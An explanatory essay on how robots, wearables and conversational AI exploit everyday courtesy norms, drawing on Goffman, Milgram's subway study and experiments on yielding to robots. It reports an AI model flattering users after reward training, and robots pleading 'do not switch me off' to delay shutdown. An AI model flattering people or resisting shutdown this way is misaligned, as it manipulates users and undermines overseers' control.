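# How AI agents in shared physical and social spaces exploit norms humans rely on

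## The everyday norms at stake and what exploiting them means

People who share a street, a train or a waiting room follow unwritten rules. They avoid staring at strangers, grant small requests, help others out of embarrassing moments, and assume that things are what they seem. Sociologists have described these rules for about seventy years, almost always as rules between humans. Robots, driverless cars, camera glasses, listening devices and conversational AI now operate in the same places, and the companies and people behind them can benefit from these courtesies even where the conditions that made courtesy safe no longer hold.

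Most of the everyday norms at stake can be seen on a railway platform on a weekday morning. People lift their bags and step back for a cleaning robot moving along the edge of the crowd. A woman wearing ordinary-looking glasses that contain a camera and a microphone glances along the row of passengers, who glance at her and look away. A man whose phone has died asks the person next to him if he can make a call on hers, and she hands it over without much thought. All of these people are behaving normally, and each is relying on something they have not checked.

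### Goffman's account of behaviour in public

The sociologist Erving Goffman supplied much of the vocabulary for these habits. The passengers' treatment of the woman in glasses is an example of what he called civil inattention, which means briefly acknowledging a stranger and then withdrawing attention so that neither feels watched. *On Doing Being a Stranger* (Hirschauer, 2005) retells Goffman's original case, in which two strangers approach each other on a pavement. Each takes a quick, open look from some distance away, lowers the eyes, and looks up again only when passing. The look must not hint at recognition, which would invite contact, or at distrust, which would be hostile. Done properly, this lets people decline a relationship with someone without treating that person as an object.

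Civil inattention takes effort. Hirschauer studied it in lifts, where strangers are close together for about twenty seconds instead of the one second it takes to pass on the pavement, and riders have to find somewhere to look and a way to seem busy. In *Inattentive in social, active in mind*, Wu and Lehtonen (2022) describe a similar effort among metro passengers in the Helsinki region, who had to work at looking indifferent when drunk strangers tried to talk to them. They also had ten passengers watch films on a virtual-reality headset during the ride. The headset suited the metro rather well, because a passenger absorbed in a device is already behaving as other passengers expect. Ten volunteers are thin evidence, but the results suggest that equipment worn on the face need not disturb civil inattention, which may also hold for camera glasses.

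The norm also depends on people being able to see where others direct their attention. Bergmann and Peräkylä (2024), in *The social organization of (in-)attention*, cite Goffman's definition of a social situation as an environment of mutual monitoring, in which everyone present can perceive everyone else with their unaided senses. A passenger can tell who is looking at her and roughly for how long, and she can look back.

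The borrowed phone involves a different concept, face, which Goffman (1967) defined in *Interaction Ritual* as "the positive social value a person effectively claims for himself" in an encounter. More loosely, it is the good standing that a person claims and that others normally help to protect. Face-work is whatever people do to keep their conduct consistent with face, their own and other people's. For example, they overlook a rumbling stomach, warn a host in advance that they will have to leave early, or let a doubtful claim stand. Goffman described the resulting harmony as a working acceptance, which need not reflect what anybody thinks. Requests for help fall under the same rules, since a flat refusal can damage the standing of the person who asked. People also have some self-interest in answering strangers, who may be trying to tell them that they dropped a wallet.

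Goffman saw that this consideration leaves people open to pressure. In a footnote, he described street salesmen who present themselves in a way that will embarrass them unless the customer buys. The reluctant customer is "trapped by considerateness" and buys to save the salesman's face and avoid a scene.

A third concept, normal appearances, refers to the signs from which people conclude that nothing around them needs their attention. According to Hirschauer, people in public actively avoid giving off alarm signals. They make themselves uninteresting, and others treat anyone they can safely disregard as trustworthy. Time's *Sociology*, a magazine account of Goffman's work, gives the example of a man caught in heavy rain. He passes unremarked if he wears a trench coat or, without one, hunches his shoulders under a newspaper. If he strolls along as if it were dry, he makes people uneasy because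 they can no longer guess what he will do next.

Pedestrians on a busy street rely on the same trust. Goffman's *Relations in Public* (1971) describes how American pedestrians glance at people approaching them from three or four paving squares away, judge that a collision is unlikely, and then stop paying attention to them. This works because each walker also makes their own course readable through posture and pace, a habit Goffman called body gloss. When two courses conflict, one walker may conspicuously keep to theirs once the other has clearly seen it, on the assumption that anyone who has perceived the situation will act safely. In Goffman's account, pedestrians and drivers both trust others with their safety. He defined a vehicle for these purposes as a shell controlled by a human pilot, usually one sitting inside it.

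In "The Interaction Order", his 1982 presidential address to the American Sociological Association (published in 1983, after his death), Goffman used the term "interaction order" for the set of rules that governs people while they are in one another's presence. He compared these rules to a traffic code or the syntax of a language, and cautioned that people go along with an arrangement for many reasons, so their cooperation doesn't prove that they would object to changing it. He had already used the traffic comparison in *Behavior in Public Places*, where he explained that norms of this type regulate how people pursue their aims but not which aims they pursue. That accounts for much of their usefulness, since strangers need not explain themselves to each other. It is also a weakness, because someone with good manners and a concealed purpose can satisfy every rule.

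Goffman acknowledged the limits of these concepts. His experience was mainly of middle-class conduct in a few regions of America, and he described the book as full of unverified assertions about what people regard as proper, which only systematic research could settle. The Helsinki interviews suggest that people also practice civil inattention outside America, but they do not measure how widely. Goffman's work therefore offers well-observed hypotheses about how people behave around one another. Experiments and fieldwork are needed to test whether people behave the same way around a robot or a pair of camera glasses.

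### Why people notice these norms only when something breaks them

Most of these acts are what Goffman called "negatively eventful," meaning that people don't notice when someone performs them but reprimand someone who doesn't. For example, passengers don't thank each other for not staring.

Harold Garfinkel, a sociologist at the University of California, Los Angeles, developed a method for finding the expectations people live by, even when people cannot report them. The researcher violates the expectations on purpose and watches what follows. In the best known of these breaching experiments, which Garfinkel collected in *Studies in Ethnomethodology* (1967), students spent between fifteen minutes and an hour acting like lodgers in their own family homes. They were polite, kept their distance, and spoke only when spoken to. Their families were mostly bewildered or angry and demanded to know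 what was wrong, asking whether the student was ill or working too hard. In another exercise, students asked friends to clarify ordinary remarks, such as what it meant to have had a flat tyre, and the friends quickly became irritated.

Two results of Garfinkel's exercises matter for machines. People had strong expectations that they could not have listed beforehand. When someone breached those expectations, they searched hard for an explanation that would make the odd conduct sensible, and lost their temper mainly when they could not find one. The exercises were demonstrations with students and had no control groups, so they do not show how common each reaction is. They do show that people notice a norm only when conduct disturbs their expectations.

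### Exploiting a norm, and norm gaps

Exploiting a norm means gaining from people following it when a condition that made following it safe is missing. A norm gap is a condition of this kind that holds between people but is missing when one party is a machine. Neither definition requires that anyone intended the result.

In the example of the glasses on the platform, passengers look away from the wearer and expect her to do the same, so that she sees them only in passing. If the glasses are recording, what she sees is saved to a file. The wearer, and perhaps the company that stores the file, benefits from the passengers' politeness, because people who stared back might have noticed the camera and objected. The gap is that ordinary human attention is visible and brief, while a recording can be hidden and kept.

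An operator can gain from people's courtesy without exploiting it. When passengers step aside for the cleaning robot, its operator saves time, but this is not exploitation if the robot also gives way dependably and stops for a child, because the pedestrian's bargain is then intact. A norm gap can also exist without exploitation, as an early example in Hirschauer's history of the lift shows. Automatic doors, buttons and precise landing motors took over the lift attendant's tasks one after another, but they could not replace the attendant's presence as a safeguard, and the unattended cabin brought new risks of crime. Automation had removed a condition of safety, but neither the lift nor its owner had taken advantage of anybody's courtesy.

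People also exploit these norms, as Goffman described. He observed that any practice for repairing an embarrassment gives somebody a reason to cause one deliberately. A person who knows that modesty earns praise can fish for compliments, and a person who knows that others will accept an apology can offend them more freely. But someone who makes a cutting remark risks getting a better one back and losing face in front of an audience. Goffman also found a rough system of checks in etiquette itself, which tends to give each participant only those rights that he or she has little motive to abuse. A street salesman, for example, has to wait while the customer decides. The central theoretical problem is how far such checks restrain a machine or the company behind it.

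Exploiting a norm differs from breaking one because it depends on people continuing to follow the norm. A cleaning robot that runs into a passenger's shins, or parks in front of her with its camera pointed at her face, has broken a norm. She notices, as Garfinkel's families did, and she can complain or kick it. A robot that never slows down because people always move is exploiting a norm. It relies on the crowd's habit of avoiding collisions when it ought to brake. Nobody is hurt or makes a scene, and this works until someone fails to see the robot coming. Because exploitation tends to leave people with nothing to report, complaint figures will understate it. The same machine can do both, and a hidden recording becomes a breach once it comes to light.

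The machines that raise these problems fall into several families, and they lean on different norms:

- Mobile robots and driverless cars depend on the way people read each other's movements and make room.
- Wearable devices, chiefly camera glasses and recording pendants, benefit from civil inattention and from the normal look of a pair of spectacles.
- Smart speakers and meeting recorders sit in rooms where people talk on the assumption that they know who is listening.
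- Conversational agents, whether on a screen or inside a robot, engage the rules of face. People thank them, answer their questions, and may find it awkward to cut them off.

The list includes machines with little or no intelligence. Glasses that only store video can create as large a norm gap as any robot can.

### How machines come to exploit norms

An operator may exploit a norm by design. Pudu Robotics, a Chinese company, sells a restaurant robot called BellaBot with a cat's face on its screen. The face looks pleased when diners stroke its ears, then cross if they carry on. When the company introduced the robot in 2020, it said the cross face was a reminder not to interrupt the robot's work. The restaurant gets its robot moving again because diners respond to signs of annoyance as they would to a waiter's, although no person is annoyed. The harm is close to nil, and many diners will know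 the annoyance isn't real. The definition covers trivial cases as well as grave ones, and how much a case matters depends on what people lose by it.

Training may reward an AI for exploiting a norm even when nobody intended it to. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days of release because the model had begun to flatter users and endorse poor ideas. OpenAI said the update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. Under the norm involved, which Goffman described, people play down their own merits and leave it to others to praise them, so a compliment from someone else is welcome and hard to turn away. A friend who praises a bad business plan may later have to face the consequences with the person who wrote it, but users could rate the model's praise before seeing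 any consequences.

Exploitation can also be an unintended side effect. Rudaz and Licoppe (2025), in *Playing the Robot's Advocate*, recorded 200 encounters between visitors and Pepper, a talking humanoid robot, at a large science museum in Paris in July 2022, half in the entrance hall and half in a laboratory open to the public. In one encounter, a girl laughed and jumped towards the robot, and Pepper said "excuse me?", as it is programmed to do whenever its microphones pick up sound without distinct words. The girl protested that she had said nothing. The adults with her treated the speech recognition failure as a lapse in her manners, explaining that Pepper had introduced itself and she had not told it her name. She then gave her name.

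In another encounter, a man asked Pepper for a joke and it said nothing. The women behind him explained he was disturbing the robot's dance. Pepper then told him to say "stop dancing" if he wanted it to stop, and when he did, it replied that it was not dancing. One of the women decided it was teasing him.

Rudaz and Licoppe conclude that the robot's apparent social skill came partly from the bystanders. They do not accuse anyone of exploitation, and they point out that the adults had purposes of their own, such as teaching a child to introduce herself. But the recordings fit the definition in a mild form. When people cover for each other's slips, each may later need the favour returned, and Pepper could not return it. Its maker and the museum gained a machine that looked more capable than it was.

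How the behaviour arose affects who should answer for the outcome. Goffman noticed that people grade offences against face by what the offender appears to have known. A gaffe is an innocent mistake that the offender would have avoided if he had foreseen its effect. An insult is deliberate. What he called the incidental offence falls between them, as a by-product that the offender may well foresee and accepts anyway, without malice. A company that scripts a wounded expression to move customers along has chosen the effect, so it is answerable for it, and it can delete the script. Where training produced the behaviour, the developer chose the reward, so it is fair to ask what that reward could be expected to encourage and whether anyone tested for it before release. An operator whose robot happens to benefit from visitors' kindness has at first committed something like a gaffe. It becomes an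 incidental offence once the operator has watched people cover for the machine, or jump out of its way, and changes nothing.

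## Theory: why norms made for people can fail with machines

Five conditions help keep everyday courtesy safe between people. Strangers can see what others are attending to, and they forget most of what they see. They need time to approach someone, risk a rebuke if they behave badly, and find it embarrassing to ask for things. Machines differ widely in which of these conditions they lack and to what degree.

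### The conditions that protect courtesy

Mutual visibility is probably the easiest of the five to lose. People see with their eyes, which also show others what they are looking at. A robot's designer can separate those two functions. Clark and Fischer (2023) point out in *On depicting social agents* that Nao, a humanoid robot, has eyes in the usual place, but its cameras are in its forehead and mouth and its "ears" are loudspeakers. Someone who watches Nao's eyes learns little about what it is recording. The gap is narrower with camera glasses, because the wearer's face still shows roughly where the camera points, though not whether it is on.

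Human memory limits the harm a glance can do. A passenger may remember a stranger's coat for an hour, but she can't replay the journey, search it for a name or send somebody an exact copy. A recording allows all of that. Some cleaning robots use their images only to steer and then discard them, so they retain less than the passengers do, but to people on the platform they look identical to robots that store everything.

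Memory also protects people by letting them stop cooperating with someone who has wronged them. Sætra (2021) refers in *Social robot deception and the culture of trust* to Robert Axelrod and William Hamilton's work on tit for tat, a strategy for repeated encounters in which a player starts by cooperating and withholds cooperation after any betrayal. Sætra notes that this kind of trust often requires a high degree of transparency, since people have to know who did what. A pedestrian whom a delivery robot has forced off the kerb can't easily tell it from identical robots in the fleet, while the operator may hold footage of every pedestrian.

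Approaching someone with a request normally takes time from both people. A woman collecting signatures outside a station can stop only one commuter at a time, and others walk past while she tries to persuade a reluctant one. A conversational agent can hold thousands of conversations at once for little extra money, but each person it talks to still gives up as much time as before. Physical robots are more limited, because a robot can wait at only one door and its operator pays for the delay. But an hour of waiting may cost far less for a robot than for an employee, which gives the operator less reason to give up on an unwilling helper.

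Bad conduct in public also carries a risk of rebuke, though a modest one even between people. Berger and Hevenstone ran a littering experiment in Bern and New York and recorded how bystanders responded. According to The Psychologist, nearly half of the acts in Bern drew some response, but only 10% drew a direct intervention. A quarter drew subtler disapproval, such as head-shaking or muttering to friends, and in 13% of cases somebody tidied up. In New York only a third drew any reaction, and 4% a direct one. In *Norm enforcement in the city*, Balafoutas and Nikiforakis (2012) observed that many laboratory participants will pay to punish someone who breaks a norm, but that there was little evidence from the field.

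Mild disapproval may do much to keep people in line, but it works only because they notice it and mind. A robot may be unable to detect a shaken head. People can still hold someone responsible for what it does. Clark and Fischer (2023), in *Social robots as depictions of social agents*, compare most social robots to employees who act on somebody else's authority. A customer insulted by a bakery assistant will blame the assistant but hold the bakery legally responsible. With a robot, complaining to a company takes more effort than frowning, and because the controls are out of sight, the customer may not know which company to complain to.

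Embarrassment works earlier than the other conditions because it keeps people from making some requests, so nobody has to refuse them. The best-known evidence comes from the New York subway.

### How hard it is to ask for a seat

The psychologist Stanley Milgram, notorious for his obedience experiments, got the idea for a 1972 experiment from his mother-in-law, who complained that nobody had offered her a seat on the subway. He wondered what would have happened if she had asked for one. That spring, ten students went into the subway in pairs, one to ask for a seat and one to observe. Each was responsible for 14 trials, and they used four approaches. Luo (2004) based this account, in the New York Times article *Excuse Me. May I Have Your Seat?*, on interviews with Milgram's former students, including John Sabini, who co-wrote the paper on the experiment.

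| What the asker did | Riders who gave up the seat |
|---|---|
| Asked directly for the seat, giving no reason | 68% (including those who moved over) |
| First asked a partner, loudly, whether it would be all right to ask someone for a seat | 42% |
| Held up a paperback and said it was impossible to read standing up | 38% |
| Handed the rider a written request | about 50% |

The direct version involved only 41 riders, so the true rate could easily be ten points higher or lower. Still, most people gave way to a healthy stranger who offered no reason. For Luo's article, two reporters repeated the request, and 13 of 15 riders gave up their seats.

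The students found asking for a seat much harder than the riders found giving one up. The first volunteer had promised 20 trials but came back with 14, saying it was too difficult. Another student was afraid she would throw up. Milgram tried it himself and at first could not get the words out. When a man gave him a seat, Milgram felt he had to act in a way that would justify the request, and his head sank between his knees.

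The students' distress may have raised the success rate. Maury Silver, who tried the experiment later while teaching a class with Sabini, turned so pale that the rider he asked jumped up and put him in the seat. Riders may have been responding to what looked like illness, which the students could not have hidden. A machine can ask without distress, or its designers can easily make it display distress.

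The other approaches suggest that riders had some defences. Fewer gave up their seats when the stated reason was as trivial as wanting to read a paperback, perhaps because a request without a reason may suggest a serious need. Fewer also did so when they had overheard the exchange with the partner, which may have given them time to prepare a refusal. Both findings would favour a machine that asks abruptly and doesn't explain itself.

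Milgram's study supports the idea that riders hardly defend their seats because hardly anybody asks for them, but it did not test this directly. The students who asked for seats were on an assignment, and the study neither varied how embarrassed they felt nor counted the requests that ordinary passengers suppressed. Some of those requests would have been worth making, such as that of Milgram's mother-in-law, who had wanted a seat but had not asked for one.

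### A worked illustration

An example with invented numbers shows how embarrassment could determine whether a habit of helping is worthwhile. Suppose people grant every small request from strangers. Help is worth between 0 and 9 points to a stranger who needs it, with every value equally likely, and the helper always loses 5 points. If embarrassment stops people from asking for help worth less than 3 points, the remaining requests are worth 6 on average, so each act of help produces an average net gain of 1 point. Without embarrassment, people ask for everything, the average value falls to 4.5, and each act of help produces an average net loss of half a point.

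Over 90 such needs, embarrassed askers make 60 requests. They gain 360 points and the helpers lose 300, for a net gain of 60. Unembarrassed askers make all 90 requests and gain 405 points, but the helpers lose 450, for a net loss of 45. The whole difference comes from the 30 extra requests, from which the askers gain 45 points and the helpers lose 150.

The result holds only if the helper loses between 4.5 and 6 points by helping. If the loss were 4, helping would be worthwhile even without embarrassment, and if it were 7, helping would not be worthwhile in either case. A lenient filter can be enough, since screening out only requests worth less than 1 would raise the average value of the rest to 5, the break-even point.

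Some of the assumptions make embarrassment look more useful than it is. The calculation leaves out the asker's discomfort. If asking causes 3 points of discomfort, which would explain why nobody asks for a benefit smaller than that, then each request produces 6 points of benefit and 8 of harm, a net loss of 2. The calculation also assumes that embarrassment tracks need, but a shy person in real trouble may not ask, and a bold one may ask for something trivial. Real helpers also refuse some requests. Milgram's subway riders turned down most of the people who asked for a seat so they could read.

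A machine's designers could in principle do better than embarrassment. If they programmed it to ask only when help was worth more than 5, the average request would be worth 7 and nobody would feel sick. But the operator would have to take into account a burden that falls on someone else. An operator who considers only its own gain will have the machine ask whenever the expected benefit exceeds what the operator loses by asking, which may be close to nothing.

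Machines' requests could also make it harder for people to get help. Suppose helpers cannot tell whether a request comes from a person or a machine, as may happen by phone or text, and that human requests average 6 points while machine requests average 4.5. Once machines make more than two-thirds of the requests, helping is no longer worthwhile on average. Helpers who then refuse everyone will also turn away people whose needs were worth meeting.

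### Why people extend norms to machines

Milgram's riders were dealing with people, and it isn't obvious why anyone would be considerate to a machine. Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass, in *The Media Equation* (1996), proposed that people respond to computers and other media automatically and unconsciously, using the social rules they apply to each other. In one experiment behind this view, Nass and two colleagues had a computer teach people facts in either a male or a female voice. Participants later said that the male-voiced computer knew more about technology than romance, and that the female-voiced one knew more about romance than technology. If the response is automatic, knowing that the thing is a machine offers little protection.

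Clark and Fischer think people who interact with a social robot are doing something closer to playing along. In their account, the robot is a depiction, like a hand puppet or a ventriloquist's dummy. People can see it as machinery, as a representation of a character, or as the character itself. They switch quickly between these views and remain aware of the machine while they talk to the character.

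In one of Clark and Fischer's examples, a robot called Smooth offered water to three Danish adults. When it said "Cheers!", a woman lifted her glass and answered in English. She then tilted her head towards her companions and spoke to them in Danish, still smiling at the robot, which would have been very rude in front of an English-speaking person. One of the men had meanwhile walked round the robot to see what it was carrying. Clark and Fischer also argue that people do not return a robot's greeting automatically, because the rate at which they do so varies too much. In one study 97% of children and teenagers returned the greeting, against 78% of people in the lobby of a Danish concert hall and 40% of participants who met a talking wheelchair in a laboratory.

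The greeting rates are weaker evidence than they seem, because they come from different robots, age groups and settings, and people don't always return a human stranger's greeting either. A person may also feel an automatic pull to respond and resist it. The woman's behavior is harder for Reeves and Nass to explain, because she was polite to the robot and then ignored it within a few seconds.

Reeves defended the automatic account in a commentary on Clark and Fischer's article. He compared robots to an IMAX film, where viewers feel their stomachs rise as the camera passes over a mountain ridge, without first working out what is real and what is depicted. In their reply, Clark and Fischer accepted that some responses to robots are fast and involuntary, but argued that this is true of depictions in general, as when people cry at films they know to be fiction.

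Other commentators objected that people treat robots as real social agents, and that the robot Smooth really had handed someone a drink. Clark and Fischer answered that saying something is "seen as" a real agent implies that it isn't one. That settles what the phrase implies, but not how people think of robots. Malle and Zhao (2023) distinguish the philosophical claim that robots are depictions from the empirical claim that people think of them as depictions. The commentary *Who's there?* questions the contrast between robots and people, arguing that people also depict social roles to each other. A waiter's cheerfulness might be an example.

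The two accounts are compatible for much of the evidence, since an involuntary pull could start an exchange and a willingness to pretend could keep it going. They differ more in their practical implications. If courtesy is automatic, an "I am a robot" notice will change little, and designers would have to remove the cues that trigger the courtesy. If people are playing along, they can stop, but some of what they do while pretending has lasting effects. Clark and Fischer make this point about football, where the character may be imaginary but the ball and the kick are real. Likewise, someone who tells a robot a secret would really have disclosed it.

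Some norm gaps can be explained without either account. Passengers who look away from a woman wearing camera glasses do so out of consideration for her, whether or not they ever treat devices as people.

### When a robot's signals mislead

Whether a robot's social cues deceive people depends partly on how those cues work. Some theorists argue that a robot deceives nobody when it triggers a reaction that doesn't depend on belief, because such a reaction can't rest on a false belief. Sætra, by contrast, calls it partial deception when someone knows what a robot is but still can't help reacting as though it were alive. Coeckelbergh (2017), in *How to describe and evaluate “deception” phenomena*, asks whether such illusions are deception at all and compares them to stage magic. The comparison fits a robot in a museum better than one on the pavement, because the audience at a magic show has chosen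 to attend.

Danaher, in *Robot Betrayal*, gives a definition that does not depend on what a robot believes or wants. A robot deceives when it uses a signal in a way that violates the expectations people normally attach to that signal, and this serves some further purpose, whether the robot's or a third party's. He distinguishes three kinds of deception by what the signal is about:

- External state deception concerns the world outside the robot, as when a medical robot misreports a patient's health to sell unnecessary treatment.
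- Superficial state deception suggests an ability or inner state that the robot lacks, such as affection.
- Hidden state deception conceals an ability or state that the robot has. Danaher's main example, which he takes from Margot Kaminski and colleagues, is a robot that turns its eyes away from someone while a concealed camera goes on recording.

Danaher regards hidden state deception as the most serious kind and thinks that superficial state deception is usually not deception at all. He argues that nobody can inspect another person's feelings, so people judge affection by behaviour and should judge robots the same way. In his view, a robot's show of care is false only if its other behaviour contradicts it. He is answering the sociologist Sherry Turkle, who holds that "simulated feeling is never feeling".

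Sætra objects that the typology's two kinds of deception overlap, because a robot that displays a quality it lacks also hides the lack. A robot that strokes its chin before replying pretends to ponder and conceals that it could have answered at once. The objection shows that some acts can't be assigned to only one kind. It weakens the distinction itself less, because people still stand to lose different things: the chin-stroking leads them to misjudge a machine, whereas the averted eyes make them lose control of a recording.

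Danaher's argument has another limit in public places. His test for genuine behaviour is whether it is complete and consistent over time, but someone passing a robot on the pavement has only a few seconds to check. He also explains the special wrong of hidden state deception as betrayal, which requires a "thick" relationship such as friendship, with a shared history and duties of loyalty. A companion robot might have that relationship with its owner. Danaher considers people's relationships with driverless cars and coffee-serving robots "thin", with duties that come mostly from contracts and user agreements. A bystander has no agreement or history with the machine, so betrayal applies least to her case.

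### Information that leaves its setting

Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity covers the bystander better. Nissenbaum, a philosopher of information technology, developed it in a 2004 article and in the book *Privacy in Context* (2010). The theory holds that information flows appropriately when it follows the norms of the setting it came from. It describes a flow by who the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what type of information it is, and the terms on which it is shared. For example, a patient may properly tell a doctor their symptoms in confidence, but sending the same symptoms to an employer breaks the norm, even if every word is accurate.

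The theory explains why "everyone could see the passengers anyway" is a poor defence of secret filming on the railway platform. A glance and a video show the same faces, but the recipients differ, because a company or an online audience may receive the video. The terms differ too, because a glance is brief and the passenger can return it. A robot does not have to send a false signal for this to happen, since even a camera in plain view can move information out of its setting.

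The most damaging objection is that the theory relies on existing norms. A busy street mixes several settings, and people there may not agree on what anyone may record. Norms also change with practice. If camera glasses became common, people might come to expect recording, which would then comply with a norm that the glasses themselves had changed. Nissenbaum anticipated part of this objection. She presumes in favour of established norms, but allows a new practice to override them if it better serves the values and purposes of the setting. Habit alone therefore doesn't decide the matter, but people can still disagree about what a street is for. Those who value it as a place to be anonymous will judge the glasses differently from those who value it as a place to film and report.

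### Whether distrust spreads

Sætra argues that repeated deception by robots could wear away a culture in which people expect honest signals from each other, and he holds the people who make and deploy the robots responsible. He describes two ways this could happen. Individuals who trust and then feel betrayed will be slower to trust again, which could happen within a generation. More slowly, a culture in which machines exploit sociability would reward people who respond less to social cues, and this could happen even if nobody noticed the deception. Sætra expects designers to have many incentives to build deceptive robots, so he doubts that the industry will regulate itself adequately.

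The argument depends on distrust spreading from robots to people, which is its weakest point. People often keep distrust within narrow limits. In Sætra's own example, someone who always praises a partner's outfits stops being a useful judge of outfits but keeps the partner's general trust. Similarly, a person who has learned that restaurant robots fake annoyance might just ignore those robots. Sætra says that spillover will occur but leaves the question of how trust in robots relates to trust in people for future research.

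Spillover seems more likely where people cannot tell which encounters are safe. A delivery robot is easy to recognise, so pedestrians can be wary of it and relaxed with everyone else. They can't do this with camera glasses that look like ordinary glasses. A passenger who has learned that some glasses record has to be wary of either nobody or everyone who wears glasses, though very few of them are recording. Helpers who can't tell a person's message from a machine's have the same problem, as in the illustration above.

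### What theory cannot settle

The argument about embarrassment needs measurements that Milgram's students did not make. Researchers would have to compare how often people grant the same request from a robot and from a person, and check whether machines ask for more trivial things. The first comparison matters because a robot that people readily refuse would do little harm by asking often.

Questionnaires alone may not show whether people are courteous to robots automatically or are playing along. Rueben (2023) warns in *Meta-cognition about social robots could be difficult* that people may be unable to report accurately how they think of a robot. Behaviour is a better test. If courtesy is automatic, it should persist when people are hurried or distracted, and after somebody reminds them that they are dealing with a machine. If they are playing along, a reminder should make at least some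 of them stop.

To apply contextual integrity, researchers still need to find out what people on streets and trains expect to happen to their images and words, and how much they agree. To test Sætra's prediction, they would need to measure people's trust in each other before and after robots deceive them. Neither the size nor the direction of the effect is known, since someone fooled by a robot might become warier of strangers or might come to prefer them to robots.

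## Experiments on courtesy and social pressure from robots

Letting a robot take the lift can delay a person by half a minute, while thanking it takes almost no effort. Since at least 2007, researchers have had robots ask people for things and counted how many comply. In the most direct comparison with human requests, people were willing to yield to a robot about three-quarters as often as to a person. A short plea or polite request from a robot still changed what a sizeable minority did. Many of the laboratory experiments relied on students, the encounters lasted minutes, and a hidden researcher often controlled the robot.

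### Switching off a robot that asks to stay on

Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues (2007) describe an early experiment at Eindhoven University of Technology in *Daisy, Daisy, Give me your answer do!*. Participants played a code-breaking game for eight minutes with iCat, a 38-centimetre robot with a cat's face. iCat gave either good or poor advice, and its manner was either agreeable or pushy. The instructions warned participants that switching it off would erase its memory and personality for ever. When the experimenter told them by walkie-talkie to switch it off, iCat begged to stay on, and its speech slowed as they turned the dial.

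All 38 participants in the analysis switched iCat off. They took an average of 34.5 seconds with the clever, agreeable robot and 11.8 seconds with the dim, disagreeable one. These averages come from groups of only 8 and 11 people, and times in the slower group varied widely. The times were measured from the instruction until the dial reached "off", so they included time spent listening to iCat plead. Some of the delay may therefore reflect participants letting the robot finish speaking, which is a smaller courtesy than granting its request.

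Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018), in *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching the robot off?*, gave participants a freer choice and added a group for whom the robot did not object. The 85 participants, nearly all students, spent about ten minutes with the humanoid robot Nao, planning a week and answering questions such as whether they preferred pizza or pasta. The experimenter then told them over a loudspeaker that they could switch the robot off if they liked. For about half of them, Nao cried "No! Please do not switch me off!" and said it was scared that it would not get light again.

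Thirteen of the 43 people whose robot protested against being switched off left it on, compared with one of the 42 whose robot said nothing. The gap is 28 percentage points, but with groups this small the true figure could plausibly be anywhere between 13 and 42. People who switched off a protesting robot hesitated for 10 seconds on average, compared with 4.7 seconds for those who switched off a silent one. Timing started only after the Nao robot had finished speaking, so listening time does not explain the difference.

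Friendliness mattered less than the researchers had expected. Nao joked and looked forward to its birthday in half of the sessions, and recorded answers in a businesslike way in the other half. The style of conversation had no significant effect on how many people left it on. People hesitated longest, for 14.4 seconds, when a businesslike robot suddenly pleaded, compared with 6.2 seconds when a chatty one did. Horstmann and colleagues suggest that the outburst clashed with the impression people had already formed. If so, the pause partly reflects puzzlement, like that of Garfinkel's families when their children behaved as lodgers, and is a poor measure of sympathy.

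Of the 14 people who left the robot on, eight said they felt sorry for it and six said they didn't want to act against its will. Three said they had been free to choose, two wondered whether it would carry on talking, two were afraid of doing something wrong, and one was surprised. Some gave more than one reason. The plea had little effect on the hesitation of people who strongly disliked robots.

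In Hungary, Őrsi, Kovács and Csukonyi (2024), in *Accepting a robot request contradicting a human instruction*, told 106 students before a task with the robot Nao that they had to switch it off at the end. When the students reached for the button, Nao asked them not to press it and said it was afraid of the dark. Thirty-five of them (33%) did not switch it off.

This is weaker evidence than the German result, although it appears to replicate it under stricter conditions. No group had a silent robot for comparison, and the 35 seem to include people who told the experimenter that they did not know what to do. The experimenter assured hesitant participants that switching Nao off would not harm it, and the description of the procedure implies that they then did so. The plea may therefore have only delayed the switch-off. The experimenter also stayed in the room behind a partition, explaining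 that this was because nobody should ever leave the robot alone. That explanation may have made Nao seem to need care.

Some students had worked with Nao as its equal and others as its supervisor. Their role did not affect how many complied, but supervisors were quicker to refuse and slower to give in. Students who felt more tension about the request were more likely to leave Nao on.

A robot can produce some of these reactions without a face or a voice. Oberlender and Erel (2025), in *It was Tragic*, asked 40 students to sort screws for about two minutes while an industrial robot arm leaned over and nodded as if it were interested. The students then switched it off. For half of them, all the motors cut out at once, as they do on most robots, and for the other half, the arm slowly folded itself up first. All 40 described the movement as if the arm were alive. Most who saw the ordinary shutdown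 spoke of something like a death, while most who saw the arm fold said it had gone to sleep. The students who saw it fold also rated the arm as more likeable and more intelligent than the other group did.

The experiment shows that a manufacturer can use a robot's movement, without any dialogue, to influence how shutting it down feels, but it did not test whether anyone would refuse to press the button. Oberlender and Erel recommend designing the movement carefully to spare people distress. A company that wanted its customers to leave a robot running would have a reason to design movement that distresses them.

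### Who goes first

Participants give up almost nothing by leaving a laboratory robot on, but Babel, Welsch and colleagues (2024), in *A Robot Jumping the Queue*, made courtesy slightly inconvenient. They asked 335 English speakers, with an average age of 42, to imagine coming home in a hurry with heavy shopping to a tall building with one small lift. In a video filmed from the participant's point of view, a humanoid delivery robot arrived at the same time, and the lift could take only one of them. Participants who let the robot go first had to wait in front of their screens for 30 seconds.

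Before each round, participants read either that the robot gave priority to humans or that it behaved dominantly and would not always give them priority. In the first round the robot said nothing, and between 34% and 48% of each group chose to let it go first. In the next round it either asked "Would you please let me go first?" or ordered "Let me go first!", and added that the food would get cold.

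| What participants had read | Would yield to a polite request | Would yield to a command |
|---|---|---|
| The robot gives priority to humans (two groups per cell) | 62% and 68% | 50% and 56% |
| The robot does not always give priority to humans | 83% | 65% |

Participants liked and trusted the polite robot more. The polite request also did better than the command in all three comparisons, by between 6 and 18 points, but none of the differences was statistically significant, and Babel and colleagues conclude that politeness did not make the robot more effective. Each comparison covered only about a third of the sample, however, and a true effect of zero would be surprising. The rise from the silent round to the spoken one is also hard to interpret, because everyone saw the silent robot first and the spoken request came with a reason.

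The researchers then asked what participants would do if a human delivery worker behaved in the same way. In one group, 86% would have yielded to a person who asked politely, compared with 68% for the robot. In two groups that heard a command, 72% and 76% would have yielded to a person, compared with 50% and 56% for the robot. Participants were also highly willing to yield to the human whether or not the person asked, but were much more willing to yield to the robot when it spoke.

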